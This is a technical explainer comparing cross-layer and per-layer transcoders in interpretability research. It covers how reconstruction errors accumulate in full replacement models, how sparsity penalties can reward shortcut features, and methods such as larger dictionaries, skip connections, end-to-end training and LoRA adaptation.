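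The result may not carry over to the 18-layer model. A CLT feature in a four-layer model has only 2.5 decoder vectors on average, so it has few layers to write to. The four-layer model's transcoders were also trained to produce the right final output, rather than to reconstruct each layer's output as ordinary transcoders are.

Because L0 counts a CLT feature only once, Bushnaq and colleagues measured sparsity in three ways: active features per layer, active features that contribute to each MLP output, and total active parameters.

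In the vision models of Chatzoudis and colleagues, PLTs did slightly better than CLTs when both replaced every layer at every token of the encoder with 32-pixel patches. The way these CLTs divided the work between layers may explain why. For each layer j, the researchers measured what share of the reconstruction ŷ_j came from the features of each source layer i. With c_(i→j) for the vector those features contribute, the share is

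```
share(i→j) = ⟨c_(i→j), ŷ_j⟩ / ‖ŷ_j‖²
```

The shares for one output add up to 1, and a layer's share is negative when its contribution partly opposes the rest. On the patch tokens, each layer's own share was by far the largest, so such a CLT has nearly the same error recursion as a set of PLTs.

### What a CLT costs

If each of the 17 replaced layers has the same number of features, a CLT feature has (17 + 1)/2 = 9 decoder vectors on average, or (L + 1)/2 for L layers. A PLT feature has one, and each feature in either design also has one encoder vector. With 10 million features, the PLTs therefore have 20 million vectors and the CLT has 100 million. PLTs with 50 million features would have as many parameters as that CLT.

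Comparing equal numbers of features therefore favors the CLT. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two at equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. They explain that a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires. They conclude that CLTs are at least as compute-efficient as PLTs for understanding circuits, a weaker claim than the lead at equal feature counts would suggest.

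They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a widely used data-center GPU, using a billion tokens. For the 9-billion-parameter model, they estimate about 3,844 hours for a CLT with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so PLTs with the same total number of features as its CLT would have about a seventh as many parameters.

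Training a CLT also takes about L times as much network bandwidth per accelerator as training a PLT. Each accelerator holds some of the features and computes part of every prediction, and the accelerators then combine those parts, which a CLT requires for all L layers together. McDougall and colleagues, in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), also report that multi-layer dictionaries were harder to train and evaluate than single-layer ones, partly because the input for each batch grows with the number of layers. This may be why they released CLTs for only the two smallest of their five models.

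Software that skips inactive features could narrow the gap in computation between CLTs and PLTs. Only a tiny fraction of features fire on any token, so skipping the rest could avoid most of the decoder arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues didn't use such software, but they estimate that it could cut the computation for CLTs by a factor of up to L/2. It would help PLTs less, because decoders make up a smaller part of their parameters.

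### A CLT that skips a step

A group of interpretability researchers argues that the sparsity penalty rewards a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for skipping intermediate steps that the original model performs. The CLT's output can then be accurate even though its features describe a computation that the model doesn't carry out, so better scores wouldn't resolve this objection.

They demonstrated this on a toy model whose computation they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. The model takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It has to determine whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. It has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention:

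```
First layer:   e = ReLU(a − b − 1)     f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
               g = ReLU(c − d − 1)     h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
Second layer:  i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

If a and b differ, either e or f equals 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for g and h with the other pair. The sum reaches 2 and i equals 1 only when the values differ within both pairs. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

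The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. The PLT features in the second layer read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features. It had eight working features in the first layer, four for the four inputs on which the answer is yes and four that fire when one of the pairs matches. These features wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output through their second set of decoder vectors.

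This CLT is the limiting case worked out above. No encoder reads an altered stream, so no error can accumulate, and a full replacement gets all 16 inputs right. But it works as a lookup table, and its graph would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, even though cutting the connection between the two layers of the toy model destroys the answer.

One commenter wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the toy model give different outputs, since in that commenter's view faithfulness is a matter of how a replacement behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Inputs other than 1 and −1 would provide such a test. A lookup table built by hand shows what can happen, though it isn't the CLT that the researchers trained. Let it compute

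```
i' = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3)
   + ReLU(a − b + d − c − 3) + ReLU(b − a + d − c − 3)
```

On all 16 ordinary inputs, which were used for training, i' equals i, but the two can differ on other inputs. For example, when a = b = 1, c = 1.5 and d = −1, g is 1.5 in the toy model, so i is 0.5. In the lookup table, the largest sum is 2.5, which is below 3, so i' is 0.

The researchers liked the suggestion and thought it might be related to their unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorized text, which should be the easiest kind. But they rejected the definition because two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no test of their outputs would reveal the difference. The commenter answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.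 That standard suits someone who wants a full replacement to behave like the original, but it is too weak for someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answer.

### Why the penalty favors shortcuts

Anthropic's sparsity penalty for each feature is tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a), where ‖W_dec‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Concatenating N vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √N, so the length grows more slowly than the number of layers the feature writes to. The tanh flattens this growth further.

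If c · a = 1 and all decoder vectors have length 1, a feature that writes to one layer has a sparsity penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76. If it writes to four layers, the penalty is tanh(2) = 0.96. Four separate features, one in each layer, would have a total penalty of 3.05. Extra decoder vectors therefore add much less to the penalty than extra features do. In CLTs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

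This also lets a CLT merge the Copenhagen chain, which is what the design is for. But the penalty doesn't distinguish a concept the model repeats from a new concept it computes from an earlier one. The researchers propose telling them apart by comparing the directions in which the layers write. If an early layer writes in a direction mostly orthogonal to the later layer's, it is computing an intermediate result and isn't just amplifying.

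Attention limits this shortcut in transformers, while the toy model has no such limit. An early feature can't use information that attention later moves to its token, so a CLT can skip only the steps that depend on information already there. A lookup table is also easy with 16 inputs but may be infeasible with the variety of real text.

GPT2-small showed signs of the same tendency. The experiment compared a CLT with a set of PLTs, both with 10,000 features per layer and tuned to average 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs, whose layers were trained jointly for a fair comparison, had about the same number in every layer. So the imbalance came from the CLT design and not from the model's activations.

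One proposed remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the concatenated vectors, so that writing to N layers counts N times as much inside the tanh. Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, tried this and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. It also produced a wider range of decoder lengths, which made the constant c harder to set. The flat part of the tanh may explain why the remedy had little effect. In the example above, adding the four lengths raises the penalty only from 0.96 to tanh(4), which is just under 1, so the shortcut still incurs about a third of the penalty of four separate features.

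CLTs also vary more between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders twice with different random seeds, matched each feature in one run with the most similar feature in the other, and averaged the cosine similarities. With ordinary training, the average was 0.81 for PLTs and 0.61 for CLTs. One possible reason is that CLT training has more freedom in which layer holds a feature and which layers the feature writes to, so different runs can split the same computation across layers differently. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this measure, since a network may have many equally good decompositions. Goodfire's replication of circuit tracing also found hints that sparse models differ in how they represent and break down a mechanism.

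### Two accounts of a software license

The group that built the toy model also compared the two designs in Gemma 2 2B, using public CLTs and PLTs. For several dozen prompts, they built graphs and calculated how much of the direct positive influence on the top output came from each layer's features. With PLTs, the running total grew roughly linearly with depth, while with the CLT, nearly all of the influence came from the first two layers.

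This evidence is weaker than it may appear because a graph assigns everything a CLT feature writes to the layer where the feature reads. A first-layer feature that amplifies a concept in layer 20 therefore counts as early influence. Harmless merging, as in the Copenhagen example, would produce the same pattern.

One prompt shows more directly how the two designs can explain the same prediction differently. The researchers asked how Gemma predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the widely copied MIT software license. In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. In this graph, the model appears to use general grammar along with some memory of this text. In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly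 to features in the first two layers, which respond to particular tokens or fire on almost everything, so the prediction looks like pure memorization.

The verb-list features seem to be real. They fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them in the opposite direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". They had a similar effect on a made-up license, which the model couldn't have memorized. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder.

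A second commenter thought this case showed only that the CLT lacked one middle-layer feature. The commenter also doubted the toy example, since a single MLP layer can compute the whole function and a one-layer account of it might be acceptable. The researchers replied that no one-layer CLT can be faithful to a model that computes the function in two steps, and that they expect the penalty to cause missing middle-layer features. They are collecting more cases to show that this one isn't an accident. They also concede that nobody knows how Gemma completes the license, so the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLTs.

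Full replacement could help settle such cases. The two graphs imply different behavior on altered versions of the license, such as one with a new list of verbs. A replacement that had only memorized the original wording should fail there, while one that had learned the grammar should still choose a verb in the right form. Anthropic's test can't distinguish the two because it measures agreement on text like the CLTs' training data, where a shortcut works as well as the real computation.

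## Ways to reduce the accumulated error and what they cost

A CLT may keep some errors from accumulating, but its sparsity penalty can reward it for skipping steps that the original model performs. Researchers have also tried larger dictionaries, skip connections, training on the model's final output and adapting the original model to its dictionaries. Each of these changes some part of the update rule for d_l, the gap between the replaced model's residual stream and the original's:

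```
d_(l+1) = d_l + ΔA_l + ΔT_l + e_l
```

Here e_l is the transcoder's fresh error, while ΔA_l and ΔT_l are the responses of the attention heads and the transcoder to the gap.

### Larger and denser dictionaries

The most direct way to shrink e_l is to give the transcoders more features or let more of them fire. Zhuo and colleagues measured how much this helps CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base. They first varied the number of features per layer, m, from 8,192 to 32,768, with an average of k = 10 active per layer. Then they varied k from 5 to 20, with m fixed at 32,768. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell as a power of each:

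```
FVU ∝ m^(−0.16)        FVU ∝ k^(−0.13)
```

Doubling the number of features lowers FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. If these fits held indefinitely, halving FVU would take

```
2^(1/0.16) ≈ 76 times as many features,  or
2^(1/0.13) ≈ 207 times as many active features
```

Starting from the largest dictionary, that means about 2.5 million features per layer, or about 2,000 active features per layer instead of 10. Increasing both together would require a smaller increase in each, about 11-fold if the two effects multiply. All of these figures are extrapolations, because the measurements cover only a fourfold range of m and of k, varied one at a time.

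Halving the FVU to about 13.5% might still not make a full replacement reliable. Ameisen and colleagues report an FVU of 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, and the replacement model built from it matched the original's top token on half of the filtered test set. This comparison is rough because the models differ. Halving a squared error also makes the error vector only 29% shorter. If later layers responded linearly and in the same way as before, the gap at the end of the model would also shrink by 29%. Larger dictionaries may respond differently, however, and the largest ones did worse in Anthropic's perturbation test.

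Larger dictionaries require much more computation. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times as fast by decoding only the active features, but this offsets little of the computation added by a 76-fold increase in dictionary size.

More active features also mean more to read for every prediction. Larger dictionaries have a different drawback, feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace one broad feature. Bushnaq and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, counting two features as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller dictionary, 57% of the features had more than one match in the larger one. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every training example and reproduce the training data without finding any general pattern.

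### Sharing active features between layers

Zhuo and colleagues also reduced the error without adding features, by letting the layers compete for a fixed total of 360 active features per token. This lowered the average FVU from 27.64% to 27.07%. They estimate from scaling fits that the same reduction would take about 14% more features or 17% more active features. The average replacement score in attribution graphs for 100 prompts also rose, from 0.577 to 0.617.

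A full replacement model can't use this selection rule directly, because it computes its layers in order. A related version gives some idea of how much error a workaround might add. It shares the active features across all the tokens in a training batch as well as across layers, then switches to a fixed threshold for each feature after training. Its FVU was 26.98% during training but 29.04% with the thresholds, an increase more than three times as large as the reduction from sharing.

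The thresholds came out too high because each one is an average over the batches in which its feature fired, and features tend to fire in bursts. As a result, only 289 features were active per token instead of 360. The scaling fit for k suggests this shortfall explains about 0.8 of the 2.1 points, so the rest probably comes from choosing the wrong features. Better thresholds might recover some of the loss.

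### Skip connections

The number of active features limits how well a transcoder can imitate an MLP. With 32 active features, its output depends linearly on only 32 directions of its input, whereas the MLP can use many more at once. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output:

```
f(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2
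```

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The matrix W_skip can approximate the roughly linear part of the MLP, so the features model the remainder.

In Pythia-160M with 32 active features, patching in an ordinary transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, and a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. With 64 active features, the increases were 1.46% and 0.59%. The ordinary transcoder should have improved with more active features, so its figures may be noisy. For Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders only with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which raised the loss more. These figures are for a single patch, so they don't show what happens when skip transcoders replace every MLP layer.

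Adding skip connections at every layer makes the fresh error e_l smaller but adds a term, W_skip d_l, to ΔT_l. An inactive feature's output stays at zero unless the gap d_l pushes it over its threshold, while the skip path passes the whole gap through W_skip at every token. This helps if W_skip responds to small changes as the original MLP does, and hurts if W_skip amplifies changes that would not have affected the MLP's output. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip path amplified errors in their GPT2-small transcoders.

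Paulo and colleagues report that skip connections don't reduce interpretability. They had a language model describe each feature and then tested the descriptions on new examples. Skip transcoders scored slightly higher than ordinary ones on Pythia-160M. But these scores cover only the features, so they don't measure any loss of interpretability in W_skip itself. A graph can still trace a signal through the matrix, because the path is linear. If an earlier feature writes the vector v, the skip path adds W_skip v to the output, but there is no description of what that step computes. Paulo and colleagues left this analysis for future work and suggested breaking the matrix into its main directions.

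### Training on the model's output

Ordinary transcoders, like ordinary SAEs, are trained to reproduce activations, and their loss penalizes errors of equal size equally, whether or not they change the model's prediction. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead inserted an SAE into GPT2-small, ran the rest of the model on the SAE's output, and trained the SAE to minimize the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, plus a sparsity penalty.

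An ordinary SAE in the middle of the model needed 69 active features per token to keep the added loss at 0.145. An end-to-end SAE needed 28 for almost the same added loss, but the activations in later layers were much further from the original model's, so the model was reaching similar predictions through different internal computations.

Braun and colleagues therefore tried a third version that also penalized the squared error in later layers. With 37 active features, it increased the loss by 0.125 and kept later-layer activations about as close to the original model's as the ordinary SAE did. Both kinds of output training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

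Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way. An SAE trains in the ordinary way for most of its training, then switches to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

```
L = ½ (squared error + α · KL),   where α = squared error / KL
```

Recomputing the weight α for each batch keeps the two loss terms equal in size. This short finetune reduced the added loss by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it at three of four sparsity levels, doing worse only at the sparsest.

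Much of the error that finetuning removed seems to have a simple form. Karvonen found that a rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit. A low-rank linear map placed after the SAE gave about 60%, and adding such a map to a finetuned SAE helped very little. The map resembles the one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on pruned neurons.

Karvonen expects the finetune to help replacement models too, but tested it on single SAEs. A full replacement also raises the question of whether each transcoder should train on the original model's residual stream or on the stream that the other transcoders have altered.

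### Output training at every layer

Bushnaq and colleagues tried both options in their four-layer language model. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy loss for their PLTs, all trained on KL divergence. "At best" marks the lowest number in a group.

| How the PLTs trained | One layer replaced | All four, each reading the original stream | All four, errors passing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | – | 0.56–0.99 |
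| All together, on the original stream | – | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| All together, on the altered stream | – | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |

The first row suggests that errors are mostly additive in this small model. The one-layer figures are averages over the four layers, so the four separate losses sum to about 0.52–0.76. Replacing all four layers at once gave somewhat more, 0.56–0.99.

Training on the altered stream (last row) reduced the best loss in a full replacement from 0.56 to 0.32. But the same transcoders did badly on the original stream, which is the input their MLPs process. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying their MLPs.

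For example, suppose the first MLP writes a concept with strength 1, and the second reads it and adds the same amount, for a total of 2. If the first transcoder writes only 0.7, the second transcoder has to add 1.3 to reach 2, so it learns to multiply its input of 0.7 by about 1.86.

| Second transcoder | Total with both transcoders, errors passing on | Total with both, each reading the original stream | Total with only the second replaced |
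|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its MLP (multiplies by 1) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Compensates (multiplies by 1.86) | 2.0 | 2.56 | 2.86 |

The compensating transcoder gives the right total only in the full replacement. In the recursion, the gap after the first transcoder is −0.3. The second transcoder's fresh error, e_l = 0.86, and its response to the gap, ΔT_l = −0.56, sum to 0.3, so the gap closes even though neither transcoder copies its MLP. An attribution graph would also attribute 1.3 units of the concept to the second layer, while the real layer adds only 1.

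Output training also made the features less consistent between random seeds. The average similarity of matched features was 0.44 for PLTs and 0.35 for CLTs, compared with 0.81 and 0.61 after ordinary training.

The adapters in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* also train inside a running replacement. With ĥ for the altered stream, each layer computes

```
ĥ'_l = ĥ_(l−1) + Attn_target(ĥ_(l−1))
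ĥ_l  = ĥ'_l + MLP_base(ĥ'_l) + T_l(ĥ'_l)
```

Here the target is the reasoning model, the base is the model it came from, and T_l is the adapter. Each adapter trains on the errors of the ones before it. Without the bridging loss, the adapters may have come to depend on each other, much as the transcoders in the four-layer model did. That would explain why partial replacement worked so much worse without that loss. The adapters don't make the base model's MLPs any easier to interpret, because those MLPs still run.

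### Adapting the original model

Another approach keeps the dictionaries fixed and changes the model around them. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted trained SAEs into a model, then used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to bring the model's predictions closer to those of the original. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains only an added product of two much narrower matrices. With one SAE inserted, this removed 30–55% of the loss the SAE had added.

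The method helped more when they inserted several SAEs at once into Llama 3.1 8B:

| SAEs inserted | Loss without adaptation | Loss with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (after layers 10, 20 and 30) | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 (after every fourth layer from 4 to 28) | 7.83 | 2.78 |

With five SAEs, the loss without adaptation was almost 10, which is worse than predicting every token from its overall frequency. The loss was higher with five SAEs than with seven, so the positions of the SAEs must matter as well as their number. With three SAEs, the loss after adaptation was lower than the loss with a single SAE before adaptation.

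These results don't carry over directly to transcoders. Each SAE replaced the entire residual stream after its layer, including what earlier layers had written there. A transcoder replaces only what one MLP adds, so seven transcoders would probably do less harm than seven SAEs of similar quality. A full replacement model also no longer runs its MLPs, so the adaptation would act mostly on the attention heads. It could make them less sensitive to the gap, which would reduce ΔA_l, or teach them to correct the transcoders' errors.

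The main drawback is that researchers would then be explaining a modified model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that inserting SAEs already changes the model, and that adaptation brings its predictions back toward the original. They also checked whether adaptation changes how the model computes those predictions. With one SAE inserted, adaptation made the activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original model's. The loss still got worse on 37% of tokens, and they haven't yet shown that adaptation leads to more faithful circuits.

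If the number of active features isn't fixed, adapters placed before an SAE can also lower the loss by making more of its features fire, which makes the SAE less sparse. Chen and colleagues avoided this by adapting only the layers after such SAEs.

### Adding the error terms back

For a single prompt, adding the error terms back as constants keeps the gap between the replacement and the original model at zero in every layer. This lets researchers study the prediction the original model made, even if the uncorrected replacement would have predicted something else.

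The correction also hides how much of the prediction the features account for. Suppose the original model gives token A a score of 10 and token B a score of 7. In the corrected model, features contribute 4 of A's points and error terms contribute 6, while all 7 of B's points come from features. The corrected model picks A, as the original does. Without the error terms, it would pick B by 7 to 4, even before counting any errors their removal causes in later layers. The graph for this prompt would explain why the model gave B a high score but leave most of A's score unexplained.

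Ameisen and colleagues describe an obfuscated request for which error terms dominate the attribution graph. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text like this, which is rare in their training data. Researchers may be especially interested in such prompts because the model's behavior on them is harder to predict.

Error terms matter on ordinary prompts as well. Zhuo and colleagues' best graphs have an average replacement score of 0.617, so about 38% of the influence on the output still starts at error terms. Karvonen notes that in earlier work on tracing circuits through SAE features, error terms were often among the most important contributors.

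The error terms are most useful when a researcher can check that they have little influence, or wants to find the part of a computation that the dictionaries do not capture.

### Matching the output by a different computation

For methods that train on the model's output, a lower KL divergence doesn't show that the replacement works like the original model, because many internal computations can produce nearly the same predictions.

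Braun and colleagues argue for accepting some of this risk. An SAE trained only on squared error can use much of its limited dictionary on patterns in the data that don't affect the model's predictions. They consider an explanation better if it accounts for more of the model's performance, so they think it makes sense to optimize for that directly. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly argue that a perfect reconstruction of the hidden activations would include parts irrelevant to performance.

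Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs scored worse than SAEs trained mainly on squared error on several interpretability tests, including on how cleanly they separate related concepts, even though both had a similar effect on the model's loss. One possible explanation is that the end-to-end SAEs represent the model's computation more accurately, and that this computation is more tangled than the tests were designed for.

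The case against compensation depends on what the replacement is for. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a replacement model should explain the original's behavior on its own, and that changing something inside it should have the same effect as making that change in the original. The compensating transcoder in the made-up example fails the second requirement. If a researcher weakens the concept by 0.1 before the second layer, the original layer's output falls by 0.1, but the transcoder's falls by about 0.19. This matters to a researcher who wants to know what would happen after an intervention, but not to one who only wants to predict the model's next token on familiar text.

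Output training may keep most of its benefit when the training loss also penalizes departures from the original activations. Karvonen compared training on KL divergence alone with training on KL divergence plus squared error. The validation loss was almost the same, but training on KL divergence alone left a much larger squared error. Braun and colleagues likewise kept most of the benefit of output training when they also penalized errors in later layers. However, each of these tests involved only one SAE. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their transcoders on outputs without such a penalty, so those transcoders' failures are weaker evidence about combined training.

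Bushnaq and colleagues also propose an alternative to transcoders that splits the original weight matrices into many simple pieces and uses only a few of them for each token. Training switches random and adversarially chosen combinations of the unneeded pieces partly on and off, so the needed pieces can't rely on one particular pattern of errors. In the four-layer model, this method added a loss of 0.32–0.42 under all three protocols. At a setting where the weight pieces added 0.42, the best transcoders added 0.23 under the protocol they had trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues think the weight pieces added more loss because they don't compensate for their own errors.
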